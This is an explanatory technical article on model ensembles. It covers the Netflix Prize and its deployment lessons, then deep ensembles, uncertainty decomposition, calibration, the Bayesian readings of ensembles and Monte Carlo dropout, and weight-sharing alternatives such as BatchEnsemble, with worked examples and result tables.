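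On 26 July 2009, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos submitted its final entry, and The Ensemble followed 20 minutes later. (*Box office boffo for brainiacs* (Copeland, 2009), a news report from the award ceremony, puts the gap at 24 minutes.) Their test errors were 0.856704 and 0.856714, respectively. The rules called for rounding scores to four decimals, so the teams tied, and BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won the million dollars because it had submitted first. On the public leaderboard, The Ensemble was ahead, with an error of 0.8553 to 0.8554.

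Much smaller ensembles won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each photograph. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reported an error of 18.2% for one network and 16.4% for the average of five similar ones. Adding two networks that had first trained on a larger set of photographs reduced the error to 15.3%. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported 4.49% for the best single network and 3.57% for six networks of different depths. This second comparison is approximate because the single network's error comes from the validation photographs and the ensemble's from the test photographs.

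### What Netflix put into production

Netflix used the two best models from the 2007 Progress Prize, although a common version of the story is that it paid a million dollars and used nothing. Amatriain explains that the KorBell team handed over its source code, and Netflix engineers chose the matrix factorisation and the Boltzmann machine. Both models were built for 100 million ratings when Netflix had more than 5 billion, and they couldn't adapt as customers added new ones. Netflix fixed these problems and put both into production, where they were still part of the recommendation engine in 2013.

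Netflix did not deploy the ensemble that won the Grand Prize in 2009. When Copeland reported on the award, Netflix was licensing the winning solution, and its chief executive, Reed Hastings, estimated that it should make the company's recommendations twice as good. Netflix then evaluated some of the new methods, but Amatriain writes that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort" of bringing them into production. He doesn't say how large the measured gain was. On the contest data, the winning entry's error was about 0.025 stars lower than the two-model blend's, and achieving that took hundreds more predictors.

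Amatriain's other reason was that Netflix's work on personalisation had moved beyond predicting ratings. When the company sent out DVDs by post, a star rating was the main sign that a customer had watched a film. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, explain that streaming gave the company much richer data, including what people watched, when, on which device, and which recommendations they passed over. They also confirm that Netflix still used algorithms from the contest to predict ratings in 2015. The Boltzmann machine was hard to reuse for other purposes, which Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for recommender systems*, attribute to its unstable training.

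### What a contest rewards and what a service needs

A contest fixes its objective in advance, and that objective may be a poor measure of what the organiser wants. One of Koren's models used only the general tendencies of customers and films, with no information about which customers like which films, so it couldn't produce personal recommendations. Yet when Koren added the number of films the customer had rated on the same day, the model's error fell from 0.9555 to 0.9278, below the 0.9514 of Cinematch, Netflix's own recommender. Koren suspected that the extra variable mostly reflects which films people remember when they rate many at once. If so, he thought, a recommender should treat the effect as noise and remove it.

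Netflix kept running into this problem after it dropped star ratings as its main target. Steck and colleagues describe neural networks that did much better than older methods on historical data, but in tests with real customers the gains sometimes disappeared, and in rare cases the results got worse. They explain that clicks and plays are only short-term substitutes for long-term satisfaction, and that a more powerful model trained on the wrong problem will solve that problem more accurately. The same is true of a large ensemble, since its members are all trained on the same target and averaging their predictions can't correct a poorly chosen one.

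The contest data also did not change, while Netflix was receiving millions of new ratings a day by 2013. Steck and colleagues retrain their time-dependent models regularly because nobody knows how quickly the predictions degrade as the training data age. Retraining the Prize ensemble would have been a large job. Contestants typically trained each predictor twice, once without the held-out ratings and once with them, and ten of the BigChaos predictors each required 34 separate models, trained on a cluster of 34 machines.

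A service that computes recommendations when a customer opens the page also has to respond within a fixed time, which Amatriain says makes complex algorithms harder to use. It can instead compute predictions in advance, with almost no limit on complexity, but those predictions miss whatever the customer has done since. The contest had no response-time limit, so entries could use slow models.

Each extra kind of model also needs its own maintenance. Steck and colleagues recall that custom-built models at Netflix usually needed their own monitoring and their own connections to the rest of the system. The Prize blend was accurate because it combined varied models, so deploying it would have multiplied that work. Distillation, which trains one network to reproduce an ensemble's outputs, can reduce the compute needed for predictions, but someone still has to maintain and retrain the original members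 to keep the ensemble current with new data.

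## What do deep ensembles do, and why is random initialisation enough?

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks that share one design and train separately on the same data. They differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples, whereas the winners of the Netflix Prize got varied members by building hundreds of different models. Researchers had long averaged similar networks to improve accuracy. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed the method as a way to get trustworthy probabilities as well.

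### The recipe

1. Choose a network design and train it with a proper scoring rule as the loss.
2. Give M networks different random starting weights. The recommended default is M = 5.
3. Train every network on the whole training set, shuffling the examples separately for each one.
4. Average the networks' probabilities with equal weights.

For a classifier, the first step usually changes nothing, because the standard training loss is already the NLL. It matters more for predicting numbers. A network trained on squared error outputs one number and gives no idea how far off it may be. The networks of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues output a mean μ and a variance σ², and they minimise the NLL of a bell curve with that mean and variance. Up to a constant, this is:

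loss = ½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

Suppose the predicted mean is off by 3. The loss is lowest, at 1.60, when the predicted variance is 9, the squared error. It is 4.5 with a variance of 1 and 2.35 with a variance of 100. Because a variance that is too small or too large raises the loss, the network learns how large its errors tend to be for each kind of input.

The ensemble's mean μ\* is the average of the members' means, and its variance is

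σ\*² = (1/M) Σₘ σₘ² + (1/M) Σₘ (μₘ − μ\*)²

If three networks forecast 18, 20 and 22 degrees, each with a variance of 1, the ensemble forecasts 20 degrees with a variance of 3.67, which is the members' variance of 1 plus the variance of 2.67 between their forecasts. Its standard deviation is 1.9 degrees, nearly twice that of any member.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried adversarial training, an optional step. For each training example, it adds a copy with every input value shifted by 1% of its range in the direction that raises the network's loss. This is meant to make predictions change smoothly around the training points. It improved results on handwritten digits at every ensemble size. On photographs of house numbers, it helped a single network slightly, and the benefit faded as the ensemble grew.

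### What the first experiments found

On the ImageNet photographs, adding networks improved both the accuracy and the probabilities:

| Networks | Error (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2 | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1 | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7 | 0.789 |

The first five networks delivered almost nine-tenths of the reduction in error that ten networks achieved.

The results for predicting numbers were more mixed. On ten small benchmarks, five-network ensembles had a lower NLL than Monte Carlo dropout (covered in the next section) on eight, but their typical error, measured as root mean squared error, was larger on eight. On a data set about yachts, for example, the ensemble's NLL was 1.18 against 1.55 for dropout, but its error was 1.58 against 1.11. Many of the gaps on the ten benchmarks were within the noise. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute the larger errors to the training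 loss, which lets a network respond to a difficult example by raising the variance instead of improving the mean.

They also trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on images of letters, which fit none of the ten labels. Ideally, the predicted probabilities would spread out over all ten digits, and they did so more as the ensemble grew. The networks agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

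### Why not train on bootstrap samples?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging neural networks gave worse results than training each network on the full data. They suggest two reasons. A neural network's loss has many local minima, so random starting weights already lead to different networks. Each bootstrap sample also leaves out some examples, and neural networks usually improve with more data.

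*Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) reports that, in simulations based on eight data sets, ensembles trained on bootstrap samples had larger errors than ordinary deep ensembles on all eight, by 3% to nearly 40%.

Some learners need more than random starts. A logistic regression has a single best solution, and training reaches it from any starting point, so ensemble members that differ only in their random start would be identical. For such learners, resampling the data is a sensible source of diversity. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) analyses a linear model in which some observations are noisier than others. With suitable settings, an ensemble whose members have both randomly drawn priors and bootstrapped data reproduces the exact Bayesian answer. The paper also derives a lower limit on how far an ensemble without bootstrapping is from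 that answer.

### Where separate starts end up

Training a network means adjusting its weights step by step to lower the loss. We can picture the loss as a landscape with a dimension for every weight, where training moves downhill and stops in a valley. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) asked whether different starting weights lead to different valleys, and whether the resulting networks make different predictions.

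Networks with different weights don't always make different predictions. Reordering a network's hidden units, for instance, rearranges its weights without changing any output. Fort and colleagues therefore compared the predictions of networks trained from separate random initialisations with those of networks obtained by varying one solution, such as the successive states of one training run.

Variations around one solution could have very different weights and still make nearly the same predictions. Networks trained from separate random starts made much more varied predictions. The starting weights contributed more to this variety than the order of the training examples did.

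This account explains why substitutes that need less compute often work less well. Snapshot ensembles use several saved states of one training run as members, while BatchEnsemble's members share most of their weights, with small adjustments for each. Gillis and Trappenberg report that snapshots typically stay in the same valley, and they cite 2026 work by Zamyatin and colleagues in which BatchEnsemble's members made nearly identical predictions.

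### Splitting the uncertainty

When an ensemble outputs 0.5 for "fox", its members may all have output 0.5, or half may be almost certain of "fox" and the other half of "dog". These cases call for different responses, and two formulas distinguish them.

The first is quadratic. If p is the probability of "fox", the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p). Writing p̄ for the members' average,

p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(1 − pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ (pₘ − p̄)²

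Expanding the right-hand side confirms this. The first term is p̄ minus the average of pₘ², the second is the average of pₘ² minus p̄², and their sum is p̄ − p̄². The second term is the ambiguity from Krogh and Vedelsby's formula, and the variance formula for the temperature forecasts has the same two parts.

The second formula uses entropy, H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ, which is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. It measures the distance between member m and the average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and averages that over the members:

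(1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘₖ ln(pₘₖ / p̄ₖ) = (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘₖ ln pₘₖ − Σₖ p̄ₖ ln p̄ₖ

The first term on the right is minus the members' average entropy, and the second is the entropy of the average. Rearranging gives

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + average divergence from p̄

In both formulas, total uncertainty is the average member's uncertainty plus disagreement. For the three networks that gave "fox" probabilities of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.45:

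| | Total | Average member | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.240 | 0.178 | 0.062 |
| Entropy | 0.673 | 0.520 | 0.153 |

With two labels and members whose predictions are close together, the entropy measure of disagreement is roughly the quadratic measure divided by 2p̄(1 − p̄). The same spread therefore counts about five times as much in the entropy measure when p̄ is near 0.95 as when it is near 0.5.

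Researchers usually call the average member's uncertainty aleatoric and the disagreement between members epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome that more data of the same kind would not remove, while epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about the right model, which more data would reduce. If the two quantities match these definitions, they can guide data collection. A hospital that finds high epistemic uncertainty for a group of patients should collect more records like theirs, and one that finds high aleatoric uncertainty needs to measure something new about each patient.

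The calculation doesn't fully justify the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic". Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either, depending on the chosen model and its input variables. The average member's uncertainty also comes from the networks' own probabilities, so it is too low if all of them are overconfident. Disagreement between random starts measures only how much the result of training depends on chance. The identical logistic regressions would show no disagreement even if they were trained on only ten examples.

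Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much of the uncertainty random starts capture. They proved that the disagreement within a bootstrap ensemble converges to a standard Bayesian measure of epistemic uncertainty as the data grow. They then split that disagreement into a part due to resampling the data and a part due to the randomness of training. To estimate the two parts on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, they made ten resampled versions of the training data and trained ten networks on each. They resampled by giving each example a random weight, so that every network still trained on all the examples.

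| | Effect of resampling, relative to training randomness | Deep ensemble's disagreement, relative to training randomness |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Skin lesions (900 images) | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| News topics | 0.42 | 0.88 |

Training randomness contributed more than the choice of data on all four tasks, and an ordinary deep ensemble captured most of it. This is the most direct evidence that random initialisation is enough for networks. The resampling figure for ImageNet is probably too high, because averaging only four networks per resampled data set leaves noise, some of which is counted as an effect of the data.

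The link to the Bayesian measure has weaker support than the results in the table. The proof assumes that the network design can represent the true probabilities exactly and that only one setting of the weights does so, and Jain and Bates concede that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks. They also suggest that a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than extra data would. That holds for the noise that averaging removes, but more members cannot supply information missing from the training set, and the resampling effect was still between a fifth and a half as large as the other part.

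### Averaging calibrated members

An average of well-calibrated networks tends to be underconfident. A calibrated network's average confidence equals its accuracy. When networks choose different labels for an input, the highest averaged probability is lower than the average of their highest probabilities. The ensemble's average confidence is therefore at or below its members' average accuracy, while its own accuracy is usually above that average.

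Suppose three calibrated networks classify photographs as "fox" or "dog". The two classes are equally common, each network is always 80% confident, and the networks' mistakes are independent. All three agree on 52% of the photographs, where their average confidence is 80% and the ensemble is right 98.5% of the time. They split two to one on the other 48%, where the average probability of the majority label is 60% and the ensemble is right 80% of the time. Overall, the ensemble is 89.6% accurate, but its average confidence is only 70.4%.

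Real networks make correlated mistakes, so averaging them has a smaller effect than it would if their mistakes were independent. Members are also often overconfident, and averaging lowers that confidence, which partly explains why deep ensembles are well calibrated.

Rahaman and Thiéry (2021) recommended calibrating an ensemble after combining its members, by averaging their probabilities and then applying a single temperature. The temperature never changes the ensemble's label. In the example, a temperature of one-third raises 0.8 to 0.985 and 0.6 to 0.77, close to the true rates. In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) compared this with fitting one shared temperature to the members' logits before averaging, and found that the two worked about equally well.

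Fredsgaard and Schmidt also gave each member its own temperature. For four networks on CIFAR-10, this improved the calibration of the single networks but worsened the ensemble's. A shared temperature improved the ensemble's calibration on three of four tasks but could worsen it on the fourth, a classification of chemical compounds with only 3,288 training examples. The labelled examples used to fit the temperature have to come from outside every member's training data. In their tests, setting aside just 1% to 5% of the labelled data usually worked best.

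The same principle applies to other training choices, such as when to stop. Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared stopping each network when its own loss on held-out data was lowest with stopping all of them when the ensemble's loss was lowest. The second rule led to longer training and generally gave the single networks a higher NLL and worse calibration, but the ensemble's error and NLL were consistently lower. Temperature scaling then brought no significant further benefit. The BigChaos team had already found in the Netflix Prize that training models past their own best point improved the blend.

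Gillis and Trappenberg note that the apparent advantage of deep ensembles over other methods narrows once the single networks are calibrated, so a fair comparison should calibrate all the methods first.

### Training members to disagree

Disagreement between members lowers the ensemble's loss when their average loss stays the same, so several groups have tried to increase disagreement deliberately. The most direct way is to train all the networks together on the ensemble's loss, but this can fail even when the training loss looks good.

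Suppose the correct value is 10 and two members both predict 10. If one moves to 15 and the other to 5, their average is still 10 and the ensemble's loss is still zero. The ambiguity and the members' average squared error both rise from 0 to 25, but the joint loss does not penalise this. On new inputs, the two errors may not cancel, and the ensemble then does worse. Jeffares and colleagues described the problem in 2023 as learner collusion, which Fredsgaard and Schmidt define as an increase in diversity that does not improve predictions on new data.

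Another way is to keep separate losses and add a reward for disagreement. In the quadratic formula, disagreement can't exceed the total, p̄(1 − p̄), which is 0.0099 when the average probability for the correct label is 0.99. Any larger disagreement requires a lower average, so the reward pulls some members away from a correct answer. Accurate networks are confident and right on most inputs, so the reward does harm on most inputs and could help on comparatively few.

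Fredsgaard and Schmidt describe the value of such methods as disputed, especially for large networks. Among the critics, they cite Abe and colleagues, whose papers include *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023). Wood and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits also cast doubt on the methods' value.

### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. The distribution starts as a prior, training data turn it into a posterior, and the prediction averages over every possible setting θ of the weights:

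p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | data) dθ

Nobody can compute this integral for a large network, so researchers approximate it. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative. They argued that Bayesian averaging is a way to find the one true model, assuming it is among the candidates, while an ensemble combines models and can therefore do better when none of them is true.

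Others replied that a deep ensemble itself approximates the integral. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (Hoffmann and Elster, 2021) sets out the assumptions under which this holds for networks that predict a mean and a variance. The usual penalty on large weights is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on zero, so each trained network sits at a local peak of the posterior. Replacing the posterior with M equal spikes at those peaks turns the integral into a plain average of the networks' predictions, which is the method of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues.

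On this view, deep ensembles do well because they cover several peaks, while most approximate Bayesian methods describe the area around only one. The weakness is that the spikes have no width, so Hoffmann and Elster replaced each one with a narrow bell curve over the last layer's weights, which increases epistemic uncertainty.

The equivalence is only approximate, because ordinary training doesn't ensure that networks land on each peak in proportion to its posterior probability. Jain and Bates add that standard Bayesian formulations don't account for the randomness of training, which deep ensembles rely on.

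If the Bayesian reading is right, adding width around each member should improve the ensemble. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, tested this on two sets of photographs, film reviews and molecular properties. They trained each network design 30 times and built ensembles of 2 to 20 members, both plain and with several kinds of width. One method, SWAG, continues the training and fits a bell curve to the weights along the way. Another, the last-layer Laplace approximation, uses the curvature of the loss to set the width. The table gives average ranks among five methods on the log score, where 1 is best:

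| Members | Plain networks | With SWAG | With last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

The Bayesian additions greatly improved a single network, but plain ensembles overtook them at around ten members. Ensembles with width remained slightly better at distinguishing inputs outside the training distribution from familiar ones, but they made worse predictions on the familiar ones.

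Jordahn and colleagues ruled out some explanations. Drawing more samples from the bell curves didn't help, and ensemble weights fitted to validation data came out almost equal for all members. On the photographs, shrinking the bell curves improved the log score in almost every case. They suggest that the approximations may be too crude, or that the problem is tuning each member separately, since individually well-calibrated members can form an underconfident ensemble.

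Based on these results, someone who can run ten or more networks should use a plain ensemble, while someone with memory for only one or two has more to gain from describing the uncertainty around each. The results don't show that exact Bayesian averaging would do worse than a plain ensemble, because none of the methods is exact.

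## Can one network run many times stand in for an ensemble?

A deep ensemble of five networks takes five times as much training, memory and arithmetic as one network. Monte Carlo dropout is the best-known attempt to avoid most of that overhead. It trains a single network and runs it many times, switching off a different random set of units on each run, and treats the runs as the members of an ensemble.

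Dropout is a training technique invented to reduce overfitting. Each time the network processes a training example, dropout sets each hidden unit's output to zero with a fixed probability, called the dropout rate, and scales up the remaining outputs to compensate. With a rate of 0.2, an output of 0.8 becomes either 0 or 1.0, which still averages 0.8. The network then adjusts its weights using only the units that stayed on, and it draws a new random set, called a mask, for the next example. After training, dropout is normally turned off, and the network makes one prediction with all its units.

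### Monte Carlo dropout, step by step

Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, which they first posted in 2015, proposed leaving dropout on after training:

1. Train a network with dropout in the usual way.
2. Run it T times on the new input, with a new random mask each time.
3. Average the T outputs to get the prediction.
4. Use the spread of the outputs as a measure of the network's uncertainty.

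If yₜ is the number predicted on pass t, the mean and variance of the combined prediction are

ȳ = (1/T) Σₜ yₜ

variance = 1/τ + (1/T) Σₜ yₜ² − ȳ²

The term 1/τ is the noise in the outcome. If four passes forecast 19, 20, 20 and 21 degrees and the noise variance is 1, the forecast is 20 degrees with a variance of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, where 0.5 is the variance among the passes. A deep ensemble's variance has the same two parts, but its networks learn a separate noise level for each input, while τ is the same for all inputs.

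For a classifier, each pass gives a probability for each label. Gal and Ghahramani trained a network on handwritten digits, then showed it twelve images of a 1, each rotated a little further than the last. The predicted label changed from 1 to 5 and then to 7. On the images it labelled 5, the probability of that label varied enormously over 100 passes, which would be a good reason to ask a human.

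### The Bayesian argument

Gal and Ghahramani argued that these passes approximate the average over all possible weights that a Bayesian neural network would compute. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Start from a Bayesian model with a Gaussian prior on the weights. Its exact posterior is too hard to compute.
2. Replace the posterior with a simpler distribution q. Under q, all the weights leaving a given unit are either at their learned values or at zero, with a fixed probability of each.
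3. Choose the learned values that bring q as close as possible to the posterior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This amounts to minimising the average NLL under q plus the divergence of q from the prior.
4. Estimate the first part with one random mask per example, which gives the ordinary dropout loss. The second part turns, approximately, into the usual penalty on large weights.

Training a network with dropout and a weight penalty already fits q, the approximate posterior over the weights, and each test-time pass with dropout left on uses weights sampled from q.

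The argument assumes dropout before every layer of weights. The digit experiment used dropout only before the last layer, which in effect treated the earlier weights as known exactly. The argument also assumes that the strength of the weight penalty matches the prior, the noise level and the amount of data. More importantly, even the best q in the family may be far from the posterior.

### The original regression results

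Gal and Ghahramani tested the method on ten small benchmarks against two approximate Bayesian methods, variational inference (VI) and probabilistic backpropagation (PBP). The networks had one layer of 50 hidden units and dropout rates of 0.05 or 0.005. Each cell below gives the RMSE and then the NLL, and lower is better for both:

| Data set (examples) | VI | PBP | MC dropout | MC dropout, 10× longer training |
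|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing (506) | 4.32 / 2.90 | 3.01 / 2.57 | 2.97 / 2.46 | 2.80 / 2.39 |
| Concrete strength (1,030) | 7.19 / 3.39 | 5.67 / 3.16 | 5.23 / 3.04 | 4.81 / 2.94 |
| Energy efficiency (768) | 2.65 / 2.39 | 1.80 / 2.04 | 1.66 / 1.99 | 1.09 / 1.72 |
| Protein structure (45,730) | 4.84 / 2.99 | 4.73 / 2.97 | 4.36 / 2.89 | 4.27 / 2.87 |
| Yachts (308) | 6.89 / 3.43 | 1.02 / 1.63 | 1.11 / 1.55 | 0.72 / 1.38 |

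Dropout had the lowest NLL on all ten data sets and the lowest or joint lowest error on nine, though some gaps, such as the difference in error on the Boston data, were well within the noise. Part of the gain came from training with dropout. On the Boston data, the same network without dropout had an error of 3.07 and an NLL of 2.59.

The last column matters for later comparisons because Gal and Ghahramani limited the training time to match PBP's, and longer training helped a good deal. *On the Importance of Strong Baselines* (2018) points out that some later work compared fully trained methods with these time-limited dropout results. The dropout figures for yachts in the previous section also come from time-limited training.

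### The spread does not shrink with more data

A Bayesian posterior narrows as evidence accumulates. In 2018, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the dropout distribution doesn't change if someone copies every training example any number of times. The training loss is an average, so copying leaves it the same, and the dropout rate doesn't depend on the data. They concede that the lemma is somewhat contrived. (It also holds the weight penalty fixed, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's theory weakens the penalty as the data grow.)

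The problem remains without either of those conditions, as a model with a single weight shows. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 2, each observation has a noise variance of 1, and the weight's prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. After N observations that average 2, the exact posterior has a mean of 2N/(N+1) and a variance of 1/(N+1). With a dropout rate of 20%, each pass outputs the learned value m with probability 0.8 and zero otherwise. A formula in *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, also gives 2N/(N+1) as the best m, so the standard deviation over passes is √(0.8 × 0.2) × m = 0.4m.

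| Observations | Exact Bayesian answer | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 ± 0.30 | 1.45 ± 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 ± 0.03 | 1.60 ± 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 2.000 ± 0.003 | 1.60 ± 0.80 |

The spread grows slightly with more data, then levels off at 0.80. The mean is also 20% too low, because the training loss is computed on each pass separately, which pushes the passes that keep the weight towards 2. In a wider model, where a hundred identical units share the prediction, the mean is 1.995 and the spread is 0.10, but more data doesn't shrink that spread either.

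This matters most for a learning agent that tries actions in proportion to its uncertainty, because the agent never becomes certain enough to stop experimenting. Gal and Ghahramani's experiment in a simulated maze fits the objection. Their dropout agent reached a good score after 25 batches of training, compared with 175 for the standard method, but it stopped improving after about 1,000 batches. They attributed this to the agent still making random moves.

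Osband and colleagues proposed going back to an ensemble, with random priors and perturbed data like those in the previous section's linear model. Each member's output includes a fixed random function that training can't change, so the members agree where there is data and differ elsewhere.

### Is it Bayesian at all?

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, call the method "essentially non-Bayesian". If each of a network's P weights can be on or off, the dropout distribution covers only 2^P possible settings, and the true one is almost never among them. They fitted a model with ten weights to data from a known function. None of the 1,024 settings matched that function, so the dropout distribution gave it zero probability and had infinite divergence from the exact posterior. Gaussian approximations had divergences between 0.8 and 4.2.

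They also object to the shape of the distribution. Dropout produces many separate peaks even when the true posterior has only one, because each peak is the learned weights with some entries set to zero. Gal and Ghahramani had presented these peaks as a strength.

A deep ensemble is also a finite set of weight settings, so it would fail the zero-probability test too. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that the predictions are useless. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) also give a formal answer in their appendix, where they replace each point with a very narrow bell curve, which gives the truth a probability above zero. However, Gal concedes in his thesis that this makes the bound behind the method quite loose, and that the bound diverges as the curves become narrower.

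The random masks can also be read as part of the prior. *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (2018) shows that multiplying units by random noise is equivalent to a prior that ties together all the weights of a unit. Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest something similar. If this reading is right, the masks at test time come from an assumption made before training, which would explain why the spread doesn't depend on the data.

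### Does tuning the rate fix it?

The standard defence is to fit the dropout rate as well. *Deep Insights* proves that, in linear regression, the best rate under the Bayesian objective falls to zero as the data grow, so the spread shrinks to zero, as it should. But it can shrink much too fast. In the one-weight model with ten observations, the chapter's formula gives a best rate of about one in 80 million and a spread of 0.0002, when the correct spread is 0.30.

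Results for deeper networks were mixed. In a network with four hidden layers, the Bayesian objective was a good guide to the dropout rate at two of three assumed noise levels. At the third, a rate of 50% scored better on the objective than no dropout but gave worse test predictions. Gal suggests several explanations, including that the rate may be part of the model rather than something to infer. A later method, concrete dropout, made the rate easier to learn during training, but Osband and colleagues note that it guarantees nothing about the distance from the exact answer.

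People often choose the dropout rate that gives the best accuracy. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) reports the highest accuracy at rates between 8% and 18% and uses 12.5%. Optimising accuracy is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the spread of predictions is the right size. Gillis and Trappenberg explain that the difficulty arises because the dropout rate sets both how strongly dropout regularises the network and how uncertain the network appears.

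Monte Carlo dropout still improves on a single network. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, trained the same design, an 18-layer network, in four ways on the CIFAR-10 photographs:

| | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Disagreement between members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.237 | 3.4% | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.210 | 2.1% | 0.022 |
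| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.152 | 0.7% | 0.037 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.230 | 3.2% | 0.002 |

Dropout achieved about a third of the deep ensemble's improvement in NLL and half of its improvement in calibration, but none of its gain in accuracy. Running more passes wouldn't close the gap, because the average over passes converges to a fixed value. (How dropout fares on shifted data belongs to the next section.)

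### Sharing training runs or weights

BatchEnsemble, the last row of the table, is one of several methods that keep explicit members but make them share something.

**Snapshot ensembles** consist of copies of a network saved during a single training run. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, rises and falls in cycles, and a copy is saved at the end of each cycle, when the network has settled. Five members take about as much computation to train as one network, but they still need five times the memory and five runs per prediction, and they are usually in the same low-loss region.

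**BatchEnsemble** shares the weights. Every layer has one weight matrix W, and member i has two short vectors, rᵢ and sᵢ, which rescale the layer's outputs and inputs:

Wᵢx = rᵢ ∘ (W(sᵢ ∘ x))

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry. If W is p by q, an extra member adds only p + q numbers instead of p × q, as *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) explains. All members can run together in one batch, but the arithmetic still grows with their number, because the batch contains a copy of the input for each.

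In Zamyatin and colleagues' test, BatchEnsemble was barely distinguishable from a single network, and on handwritten digits even the weights of its four members were almost the same. They suggest this is because rescaling can reach only a tiny part of the weight settings open to separate networks. That can't be the whole reason, because a dropout mask is also a rescaling, by zeros and ones, and the dropout passes disagreed ten times as much. It seems more likely that, as Gillis and Trappenberg suggest, the training signal through the shared weights overwhelms the small differences between members. The original BatchEnsemble paper reported better results, with wider and deeper networks and three to five times as many passes over the data. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute much of that gain to the larger networks.

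Havasi and colleagues proposed **multi-input multi-output networks** in 2021. The ensemble members share every layer except the first and last. During training, the network receives several unrelated photographs at once and labels each with a separate output, which leads it to form nearly separate subnetworks. At test time, every input slot receives the same photograph, so one run gives several predictions, which are then averaged. The subnetworks have to split the network's capacity, so the method suits large networks and only a few members.

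Weight sharing has worked much better on tabular data. TabM (Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko, 2024) combines a plain neural network with a variant of BatchEnsemble and trains all the members at the same time. In their comparison, it was the strongest neural network for tables and did better than an ordinary ensemble of separately trained networks of the same kind. Although its members were weak individually, their combined predictions were strong. A likely reason for the difference is that networks overfit easily on tables, so sharing weights may help by restraining the members, whereas on photographs it mainly removes their variety. These results concern accuracy on tables, and don't show that disagreement between TabM's members is a good measure of uncertainty.

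### What each method costs

Take a network with 100 inputs, ten weight matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 between its hidden layers, and 10 outputs. It has 10.11 million weights, ignoring the small bias terms. The table shows what five members cost with each method, with training and prediction measured in multiples of one network:

| | Training | Arithmetic per prediction | Weights to store | Diversity |
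|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 5 | 50.6 million | Highest |
| Snapshot ensemble | about 1 | 5 | 50.6 million | Lower, usually one valley |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 or more | 5 for five passes | 10.1 million | Moderate, set by the dropout rate |
| BatchEnsemble | 1 to 5 | 5, in one batch | 10.2 million | Close to none on photographs |
| Multi-input multi-output | about 1 | about 1 | 10.6 million | Depends on spare capacity |

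The compute needed to train BatchEnsemble depends on whether each member sees a fifth of every batch or all of it. Training with dropout can take more compute than training a single network without it, because networks trained with dropout take longer to converge. Dropout can also need much less compute per prediction than the table shows if it is on only before the last layer, because the earlier layers then run just once. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2020 study by Brosse and colleagues in which this shortcut clearly improved on a single network's probabilities but recovered only part of the benefit of using dropout throughout the network.

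## Do ensembles stay calibrated when the data change, and would one larger network do as well?

A network can be well calibrated on its test set and badly calibrated on altered copies of the same examples. Zamyatin and colleagues tested their single 18-layer network on copies of the CIFAR-10 test photographs with severe artificial corruption. Its accuracy fell from 94.1% to 55.8%, and its calibration error rose from 3.4% to 32.3%. If the network was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence on the corrupted copies was still about 88%.

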